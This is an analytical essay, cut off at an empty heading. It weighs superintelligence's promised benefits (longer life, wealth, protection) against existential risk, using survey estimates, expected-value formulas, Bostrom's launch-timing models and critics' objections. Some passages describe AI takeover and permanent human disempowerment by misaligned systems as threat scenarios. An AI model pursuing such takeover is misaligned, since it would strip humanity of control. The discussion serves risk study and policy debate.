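# Whether the promised benefits of superintelligence can justify existential risk

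## What is promised, what is risked and how the two are compared

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Nobody has built it, though OpenAI, Anthropic and several rivals are trying to. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A fair number of the people working towards superintelligence think it carries a substantial existential risk. Some of them stay because they hope to make the technology safer. Others think the benefits justify the gamble, which raises the question of how large the benefits would have to be.

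The tension between AI's promise and its risks is older than the current boom. *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes an example from June 2015. Sam Altman told a tech conference that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and that great companies would come along in the meantime. He then announced that he had just funded a venture in AI safety research. The venture was OpenAI, which he now runs.

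### The benefits and the losses

Longer and healthier life is the promised benefit that matters most to the argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) describes regrown neurons for people with Alzheimer's disease, cancer treatments without the side effects of chemotherapy, and therapies that restore youthful vigour to old people. He counts about 170,000 deaths a day and hopes that superintelligence could prevent most of them.

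Another promised benefit is higher consumption, meaning more goods and services for people to enjoy. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the premise that growth comes from new ideas and that a computer program can run as a million copies, each a capable researcher. If this led to growth of 10 per cent a year, world incomes would rise more than fiftyfold in 40 years, according to SIEPR. By comparison, real income per head in the United States doubled over the past 40 years.

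Supporters also hope that superintelligence would protect against other dangers. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence on humanity's side could help states avoid war, counter engineered diseases and warn of the consequences of very large decisions. This benefit is unusual because it would reduce existential risk from other sources, so any estimate of the risk superintelligence adds has to account for the risk it might remove.

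Of the possible losses, extinction is the simplest to define. "It really is about literally everyone on the planet dying," Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He thinks this is the most likely outcome. Permanent disempowerment is harder to picture. People would go on living, perhaps in comfort, but machines would make every important decision and humans could never regain control. The safety researcher Paul Christiano had something like this in mind when he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

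Even if AI stays under human control, a government or a company could use very capable systems to watch, censor and rule everyone else. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, regards fears of an AI takeover as overblown, yet he told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, 23.5 per cent put the centralisation of power among their three greatest worries for 2025 to 2030, making it second only to weapons and cyberattacks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives about a 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of eight large democracies (including the United States, Germany and India) will have slid into authoritarianism by 2040. When rapid progress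 is not assumed, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

The physicist Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the benefits and dangers of superintelligence come from the same systems. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and electronics but also to nuclear weapons, and he sees no way people could have had the benefits without the weapons. A system that understands biology well enough to cure every disease also understands it well enough to design a plague. Jones, writing from an economic perspective, suspects the same link. If they are right, comparisons should not pair the largest imaginable benefit with the smallest imaginable risk, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is probably too weak to deliver that benefit.

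### How likely experts think the worst is

The largest body of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Respondents were asked for the probability of future progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, gives a median answer of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the year before. The spread of answers matters more than either average. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* puts the lower quartile of the 2024 answers at 1 per cent and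 the upper quartile at 25 per cent, with some respondents answering 100 per cent.

A smaller, newer poll found similar views. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or more, and nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall.

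Estimates from inside the companies drew far more attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* includes what many retellings left out, that Hubinger was giving his own view, not Anthropic's official estimate, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gives a figure of at least 10 per cent, which he finds absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

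The best-known declaration from more senior figures is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". Altman, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed it in mid-2023. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists all three among the signatories. The statement gives no probability, so it is compatible with a risk of 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

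Several of these sources give a 10 per cent estimate, but for different events. The AI Impacts median covers extinction and disempowerment together, with no deadline. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction, within ten years. NDTV also reports a 10 per cent estimate from more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, but for more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, if nobody introduces further safeguards. A million deaths would be a horror, but more than 99.9 per cent of humanity would still be alive. The meaning of a figure can also change as people repeat it. On TVW, Aaron Scher of MIRI described the AI Impacts median as a chance that the technology "kills us all", leaving out disempowerment.

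Deadlines and conditions vary just as much. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent and gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both figures appear in the notes to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Weighing the benefits of superintelligence against its risks requires an estimate of the risk if it is launched. Suppose a researcher puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and the chance that superintelligence arrives at 50 per cent. If only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, the researcher must put the risk from launching it at about 20 per cent.

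The results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about one in ten. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which the survey drew its names. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them take the "existential-risk perspective" for granted. An audience at a Harvard event on the subject, asked a slightly altered version of the main question before the speakers began, gave a median of about 50 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports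 that the experts who know least about AI safety are the least worried. Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic complaint, that nobody can prove or disprove such claims. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, partly agrees. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and said in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Khlaaf's complaint applies to low estimates as well as high ones, so a confident 0.1 per cent is no better supported than a confident 50 per cent.

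### The arithmetic of the trade

People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one and 34 per cent a slower one. Their answers don't show each researcher's risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still better than holding back. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey about AI and national security, asked for such a cutoff, and 61 per cent of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

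The usual way to work out a cutoff is expected value. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results, so that a one-in-ten chance of £100 is worth £10. Now let V₀ be the value of a future without superintelligence, V₁ the value of a future in which a launch goes well, and p the catastrophe probability, which here means the chance that launching kills everyone. If that outcome counts as zero, a launch is worth (1 − p) × V₁. It beats not launching when

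(1 − p) × V₁ > V₀

and, after dividing by V₁ and rearranging, when

p < 1 − V₀ / V₁

A person might have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 60 if it arrived and went well. If failure would kill them immediately, launching raises their life expectancy only when the risk of failure is below 1 − 40/60, or one third. Launching gives an expected 48 years at a 20 per cent risk and 36 at a 40 per cent risk, compared with 40 without it.

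Only the ratio of the two values matters, and even a modest ratio can justify a surprisingly large risk. The table inverts the formula to show how many years a successful launch would have to offer that same person to break even. The calculation assumes the survey figures are accurate, although there are good reasons to doubt them.

| Catastrophe probability | Where the figure comes from | Years needed, against 40 without superintelligence |
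|---|---|---|
| 1% | lower quartile, AI Impacts | 40.4 |
| 10% | median, AI Impacts | 44.4 |
| 25% | upper quartile, AI Impacts | 53.3 |
| 50% | Irving | 80 |

If the median researcher's estimate of the risk is right, four and a half extra years of life would be enough to offset it. Bostrom assumes that people would live about 1,400 years after a successful launch, and calculates that the highest acceptable risk is 97 per cent.

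The formula does not yet account for disempowerment or lost liberty. If the catastrophe leaves people alive, in a condition worth V₍c₎ instead of zero, the cutoff becomes (V₁ − V₀) / (V₁ − V₍c₎). If life under permanent machine rule were worth the equivalent of 20 good years, the cutoff would rise from one third to one half. If it were worse than death, at minus 20, the cutoff would fall to a quarter. Liberty can also be lost in the future that counts as a success. If a surveillance state made each of the 60 years three quarters as good, they would be worth 45, and the cutoff would drop from 33 per cent to 11 per cent.

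### Four choices behind every answer

Supporters and opponents of the gamble agree on the algebra but disagree about what goes into it. The arguments in the following sections depend on four choices: which baseline to use, whose interests to count, what unit to measure benefits in, and which options to consider.

The baseline is what people expect to happen if nobody builds superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio compares the present course to Russian roulette, while Bostrom compares it to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The comparisons have different baselines, because refusing to play roulette is safe but refusing surgery leaves the patient with a failing heart. Small changes to the baseline change the answer a lot. If ordinary medicine and weaker AI would lengthen the 40 years to 50, the cutoff falls from one third to one sixth. If war or engineered disease would cut them to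 30, it rises to one half.

Philosophers have two main views on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, a choice is good or bad according to its effects on people who exist, and people who might come to exist later do not count. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts too, so the loss from extinction includes every later generation as well as the present one. Both V₀ and V₁ then become enormous, and the cutoff depends heavily on how long humanity would have survived without superintelligence. The cutoff also varies among people alive today. If everyone were offered 20 more years, an 80-year-old with 8 years left would have a cutoff of 71 per cent, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left would have a cutoff of 25 per cent. Jones similarly notes that an extra thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one. He also worries that the entrepreneurs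 who build AI may like risk more than the average person does. Some critics reject adding up gains and losses across people at all, because it lets one person's gain offset another's death.

The cutoff depends on the unit of benefit, and the worked case counted years without adjusting for their quality. Quality-adjusted life-years weight each year by how good it is to live, so if life after a successful launch were twice as good, the 60 years would count as 120 and the cutoff would rise to two thirds. Diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit adds less welfare than the one before, lowers the cutoff. If the value of a life grew only with the square root of its length, the cutoff would fall from one third to 18 per cent. The effect can be drastic when the unit is consumption. In one of Jones's models, the acceptable risk is 4 per cent if AI only raises consumption, but 25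 per cent or more if it also halves mortality.

The formula compares launching now with never launching, but governments and companies could also wait. Suppose the risk today is 20 per cent and five years of safety research would halve it. For the person with 40 years left without superintelligence or 60 with it, launching now is worth 48 expected years, compared with 40 for never launching. Waiting is worth 54.5, which is the five years plus 90 per cent of the remaining 55. A risk can therefore be well below the cutoff and still be a bad one to take today. This calculation assumes the person survives the wait, but at 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people would die during it.

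## The case for accepting high risk for the sake of people alive today

Nick Bostrom, who became known for warning about existential risk, circulated a working paper in February 2026 that argues in detail for accepting a great deal of it. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and asks when superintelligence should be launched for their sake. About 170,000 of them die every day, or 62 million a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book on the subject *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom points out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

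On this view, if a successful launch would prevent most deaths, each year of delay means tens of millions of preventable deaths, and anyone who wants a pause has to show that it would save more lives than that. The argument does not require AI to be safe. Even allowing for very high risks, Bostrom calls it "clear" in the PDF of the paper that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the version he posted online, he wrote "plausible".

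### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Bostrom takes 40 years as the average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If that risk stayed constant, people would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

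The break-even formula from the previous section, 1 − V₀/V₁, then gives a risk cutoff of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. At a risk of exactly 97 per cent, a launch gives each person a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years, or 42 years on average.

The general version uses mortality hazards. A mortality hazard is the chance of dying per year, and if it stays constant its inverse is remaining life expectancy. Let m₀ be the hazard without superintelligence and m₁ the hazard after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. Life is then worth q₀/m₀ without a launch and q₁/m₁ after a successful one, and launching is better when the catastrophe probability p satisfies

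p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch were twice as good, the cutoff would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent, and if it were ten times as good, to 99.7 per cent. Quality matters much more when the gain in years is small. With 60 years instead of 1,400, making life ten times as good raises the cutoff from 33 to 93 per cent.

Bostrom considers the 1,400 years conservative, because a superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. He adds that the 97 per cent cutoff applies to human extinction, and that a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, might leave some or all people alive. If misalignment were certain and led to extinction in nine cases out of ten, the probability of extinction would be 90 per cent, still below the cutoff.

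### How long to wait

Few people who want to slow AI down want to do without it for ever. Most of them hope that researchers can make it safer first, so Bostrom adds the option of waiting. In this model a launch today has a catastrophe probability of p₀, and safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. After t years the risk is p₀e^(−rt), where r measures the pace of safety work. An improvement of 10 per cent a year corresponds to r = 0.105. The expected remaining life of someone alive today, if the launch comes at time t, is

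E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time people expect to live during the wait. The part after it multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best delay is the t at which E(t) stops rising, and calculus gives

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

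With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and r = 0.105, the fraction (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁) is 5.37. For a starting risk of 20 per cent, the bracket is therefore 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing that by r gives a best delay of 0.67 years, or about eight months. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the bracket is 2.68, its logarithm is 0.99 and the best delay is 9.4 years.

The risk at the moment of launch is about 19 per cent in both cases, which looks odd until one considers what a single extra year of waiting does. At a risk of 19 per cent, that year costs 28.5 expected years of life per person, because 2.5 per cent of people die during it and each of them had an 81 per cent chance of living another 1,400 years. The same year gains 27.5 expected years by making the launch safer, plus the one year that people live while they wait, so the two sides balance. At 50 per cent there is more risk to remove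 and the gain from waiting is far larger than the cost. At 5 per cent the cost is larger. In symbols, waiting stops paying when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The starting risk does not appear in this formula, so it has no effect on the launch threshold p*. It determines how long the risk takes to fall to that threshold.

The longer delay adds far more expected life than the shorter one. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, the wait of 9.4 years raises expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the population dies before the launch. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, the eight-month wait adds less than one year to an expected 1,120 years.

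The table, which follows Bostrom, gives the best delay for other combinations of starting risk and safety progress. For a starting risk of 95 per cent and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, he prints 14.3 years, but this appears to be a mistake, because his formula gives 31 years.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
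| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety research moves fast, researchers finish the necessary work within a few years, and if it makes hardly any progress, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime.

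Raising the 1,400-year figure, which online critics called arbitrary, does very little to justify launching today if waiting is an option, because people who survive the wait can still gain the longer life later, at better odds. One critic suggested that a million years would have made an immediate launch the answer almost everywhere. Under the formula, however, with safety improving by 10 per cent a year, even an infinitely long life would raise the launch threshold only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. A much smaller benefit would change the answer, with the threshold falling to about 6 per cent if success meant living 60 years instead of 40.

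The assumed death rate during the wait is more doubtful than the 1,400 years. A constant hazard of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of humanity, or some 200 million people, would die in the first year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the true figure is 62 million, about 0.75 per cent. The model gets the average lifespan right but spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today will die several decades from now. Correcting only this rate lowers the launch threshold from 19 per cent to 6 per cent and, for a starting risk of 20 per cent, lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but the recommendation is still very different.

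### Discounting, better lives and caution

The calculations so far give a year of life in the 31st century the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate, which reduces the value of benefits for each year they are delayed. Bostrom uses 3 per cent as his middle case. Discounting shrinks the centuries of extra life much more than the decades that people stand to lose, so it favours caution. In the choice between launching now and never, a 3 per cent rate cuts the risk cutoff from 97 to 44 per cent. In the timing model, it lowers the launch threshold to 15 per cent. The best delay can also become very long. If safety improved by only 0.1 per cent a year from a starting risk of 80 per cent, the best delay would be 612 years, so nobody alive today would live to see the launch.

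A better life after the launch has the opposite effect, but only up to a point. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent, a doubling in the quality of life raises the launch threshold from 15 to 25 per cent. As quality rises without limit, the threshold approaches

(m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

where ρ is the discount rate. Here that comes to 34 per cent. At any higher risk it is better to wait, however wonderful the life on offer.

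Discounting can also favour either a later or an earlier launch. If superintelligence would only lengthen life, an impatient person values the extra years less and prefers to wait. But if it would also make life much better, the same person sees each year of ordinary life before the launch as a loss and prefers to launch earlier.

The third adjustment is for the diminishing marginal utility of extra years. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, although the average number of years is the same. Bostrom represents this with a parameter, gamma, that measures how fast the value of extra life falls off. He sets it at 0.26, a typical result in studies of how people value length of life. This lowers the simple cutoff only slightly, from 97 to about 93 per cent, but a higher gamma would lower it much more. At 1 or above, immediate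 death is infinitely bad in his formula, so no risk of it is acceptable.

The next table adds these adjustments one at a time, again with safety improving by 10 per cent a year.

| Assumptions | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% | Risk at launch, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Discount rate, and life twice as good after launch | no delay | 6.7 years | 25% |
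| The same, with gamma at 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

For a starting risk of 50 per cent, none of these adjustments overturns the basic result that people should wait some years and then launch at a risk most would find alarming. The risk at launch depends much more on the pace of safety work than on these adjustments. With all three, it is about 4 per cent if researchers can halve the risk every year, and 48 per cent if they can remove only 1 per cent of it a year.

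### Waiting until the system exists

Safety work probably won't advance at a constant pace. Until a superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they could examine the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after the system is built and before it is widely deployed. In his main scenarios the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, then at 25 per cent for a year, at 5 or 10 per cent for five years and at 2 per cent from then on. On this schedule, a pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk roughly in half.

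If the system existed today and had a 20 or 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, the best pause under the slower of those schedules would be 1.3 years. It would be 3.6 months at 5 per cent and 6.3 years at 80 per cent. The same few figures recur because they mark the dates when he assumes progress slows. He gives reasons for the order of the phases but has no measurements of the rates, so the pause lengths depend on his guesses.

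The burst of progress also gives people a reason to hurry beforehand. In one scenario the system is ten years away, safety improves by 5 per cent a year in the meantime and the risk today is 50 per cent. Bostrom calculates that if people could have the system at once, they should take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But launching early would mean a risk of about 26 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent after ten years of ordinary safety work and the same pause.

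Death rates could also change before the launch. Powerful but unfinished AI might spread biological weapons or set off a war, which would make waiting more dangerous. If the yearly chance of dying doubled, the best pause starting from a risk of 20 per cent would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months. If ordinary medicine instead cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause starting from a risk of 50 per cent would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90 per cent. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence might then make sense, since most people could expect to live to see it.

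Several readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety work in detail. One called this a glaring omission in a paper whose argument rests on 170,000 deaths a day. He answered that longevity research had been slow and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to start any pause as late as possible. Others asked about brain preservation, which might let people who die during a pause benefit from superintelligence later. He agreed that progress in brain preservation would make the optimal delay longer, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for it.

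### Tests in place of a fixed date

In a further model, Bostrom drops the assumption that the decision-maker knows the risk. It could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely at the outset, so the average is 50 per cent. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing the test equals the system's risk, so a system with a 30 per cent risk fails 30 per cent of the time. Apart from the effect of the safety work itself, a single pass would lower the estimated risk from 50 per cent to about 20, and a single failure would raise it to about 80.

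If the system can be tested, people should settle in advance on a rule for deciding when to launch, rather than a date. They launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. Testing can lengthen or shorten the average delay. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, where safety improves faster in the later years, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. People are better off with the tests in every scenario, though by less than 4 per cent. The tests he assumes can pick out a terrible system but can't reliably tell a risk of 10 per cent from one of 20. They are also useless unless the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

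### Priority for the worst off

The best launch date varies from person to person. An 85-year-old with heart disease can't wait ten years for a safer launch, while a healthy student can. People living in misery also have less to lose than people who are comfortable. Many philosophers and economists think that policy should give extra weight to the worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain and the least time to wait. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, because their lives are much shorter.

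This depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom rejects the view that old people are better off because they have already lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug, of which there is only one dose. The child's claim to it does not seem stronger just because he has lived for less time. A harder objection for Bostrom is what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. On that view, superintelligence offers less, the young have more to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date is significantly later.

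His reply is that people find extra years unappealing because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence about the value of a thousand more years, which nobody has experienced.

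The argument also assumes that poor and sick people would get the treatments. Some readers doubted this, and in the paper Bostrom leaves aside how the gains would be divided between countries or between the owners of the technology and everyone else. If the rich got most of the extra years and everybody shared the risk, giving priority to the worst off would favour a later launch or none at all.

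### What the argument leaves out

Bostrom acknowledges that he has excluded a lot. He had planned to examine the question from an impersonal view as well, but dropped that part because the paper was already long, and says he may never return to it. He also leaves out simulations, digital minds and other matters that he calls "arcane". His models allow only two outcomes, long life or death, so they omit a launch that leaves people alive under permanent tyranny. He adds that nobody controls the launch date and that attempts to impose a pause could backfire. For these reasons his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy.

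The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds these disclaimers inadequate. He has learned more about AI from Bostrom than from almost anyone, and the paper shocked him. He calls the stated restriction to people alive today a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusion whenever someone attacks it. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim but retreats to a more defensible one when challenged. Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis and postpone the one about future generations. He dreads policymakers reading the paper and worries that it will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

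Someone made the same charge in the discussion under the online version, and predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in favour of speed and ignore its conditions. Bostrom found that plausible, saying that this happened to much of his work and that he was no good at staying "on message". He also said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He sees it as one part of a more complicated morality, and thinks it is worth knowing what each part implies by itself. Examining a view this way is normal in philosophy, which answers the complaint that he should not have written the paper. It is a weaker defence of how he wrote it. As another critic pointed out, the conclusion compares the launch to surgery and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, without repeating that both verdicts depend on leaving out everyone not yet born.

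Haggstrom also says that in some cases an immediate launch is optimal in the model at a risk of 95 per cent. This is true only if safety work achieves nothing and later years are not discounted. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the entry in the same row of the table is "never". His stronger objection is about what people want. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and expects they would refuse even 1 per cent. Overriding such answers for people's own good would be paternalism, and he adds that Bostrom never mentions consent.

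### Killing 97 per cent to extend the lives of 3 per cent

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader thought this undermined the whole argument, and gave the example of a machine that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, against 40 without the machine, so under the simple model using it would be an improvement, though almost everyone would call it an atrocity. The reader then argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse, because a failed launch leaves nobody, while the machine leaves about 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild.

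Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that a launch at 97 per cent risk would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He also said there may be a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing technology to advance, even if the results are the same. His third answer was that the machine would produce extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors, while in the gamble everyone shares the same fate.

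The first answer is fair, but the objection still applies at lower levels of risk. If safety improves by 5 per cent a year from a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best time to launch under the timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32 per cent. Measured in life-years, that is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity to benefit the rest. The second answer fits bystanders better than developers, who would carry out the launch. The third identifies a real difference between the two cases. But the gamble avoids inequality only because nobody survives if it fails, and anyone who cares at all about later generations would prefer that some people lived.

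### Children and a world that continues

Most people care about later generations to some extent. Several critics argued that this makes the model wrong even about people alive today, who want happy children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom considers love of family in the paper. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Online, he conceded that the wish for the world to continue belongs in the analysis he had set aside.

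One reader changed Bostrom's model so that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety improving by 10 per cent a year, this moves the best launch date from 9.4 years away to almost 20, and lowers the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. Near the best date, a few extra years of delay do each person little harm while the risk keeps falling, so even a modest concern for the future makes the launch much safer. This criticism is more damaging than the arguments about tone because it keeps Bostrom's mathematics and changes his assumption about people's motives only slightly.

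Another critic applied this reasoning to earlier generations. By its logic, people who expected to live another 30 years should have risked everything for a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years. If any generation had been offered that bet and lost, nobody would be here to discuss superintelligence. Bostrom replied that governments already take a narrower view than his. They spend far more on current citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and they leave large debts to their successors. The critic accepted that people care less about the future than the present, but argued that they would still care about extinction even if everyone alive now were happy. Few politicians, for example, would be unconcerned to learn that all of humanity had become infertile.

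In the model, a three-year delay today does not lead to three more years next year and so on for ever, because the risk keeps falling towards a fixed threshold. Bostrom thinks endless delay could still happen in practice. People put off unpleasant things when the moment arrives, as swimmers do at the edge of cold water. If healthy middle-aged people always make the decision, each new group of them may also prefer to leave the gamble to the next.

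### Defenders who go further

Some readers thought Bostrom had been too cautious. One argued that policy should generally serve the billions of people who are alive or soon will be, and that a pause would do them grave harm by slowing medical progress. He accused the critics of treating this as a taboo, even though their own parents are among those who would die. He also argued that future people can't have anything like equal weight. He called giving them equal weight a "ghastly moral stance", because there might be more than 10²³ of them and the interests of everyone alive today would then count for almost nothing.

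He also denied that ordinary people care much about the distant future. He pointed out that birth rates are falling worldwide, that political debate is about the living, and that people keep choosing cheap fuel over protecting the climate. He cited work by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in plain terms did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. This is reasonable evidence that most people give the far future less weight than philosophers such as the younger Bostrom did. In the modified model, however, a sacrifice of only 10 per cent reduced the launch risk by two thirds, and falling birth rates don't show that people would refuse to make it.

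The defender and an opponent also disagreed about whether slowing research counts as harm. The opponent said that a government that slows research fails to prevent deaths from cancer but doesn't cause them, whereas a factory that releases carcinogens does. Patients can sue the factory but not a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure. The defender replied that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation, because it uses force to stop people who are willing to help. That comparison works if the surgeon endangers only a patient who wants the operation, but it is less convincing if the operation could also kill everyone else in the hospital. The defender admitted that his case for speeding up depends largely on the risk being low.

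## The case that greater wealth justifies little risk

Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence rests on extra years of life. Supporters also promise great wealth, but that is a much weaker reason to risk extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how much risk an economist should accept for faster growth. He calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up", but the models are useful for showing which assumptions most affect the answer.

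### When to switch the machine off

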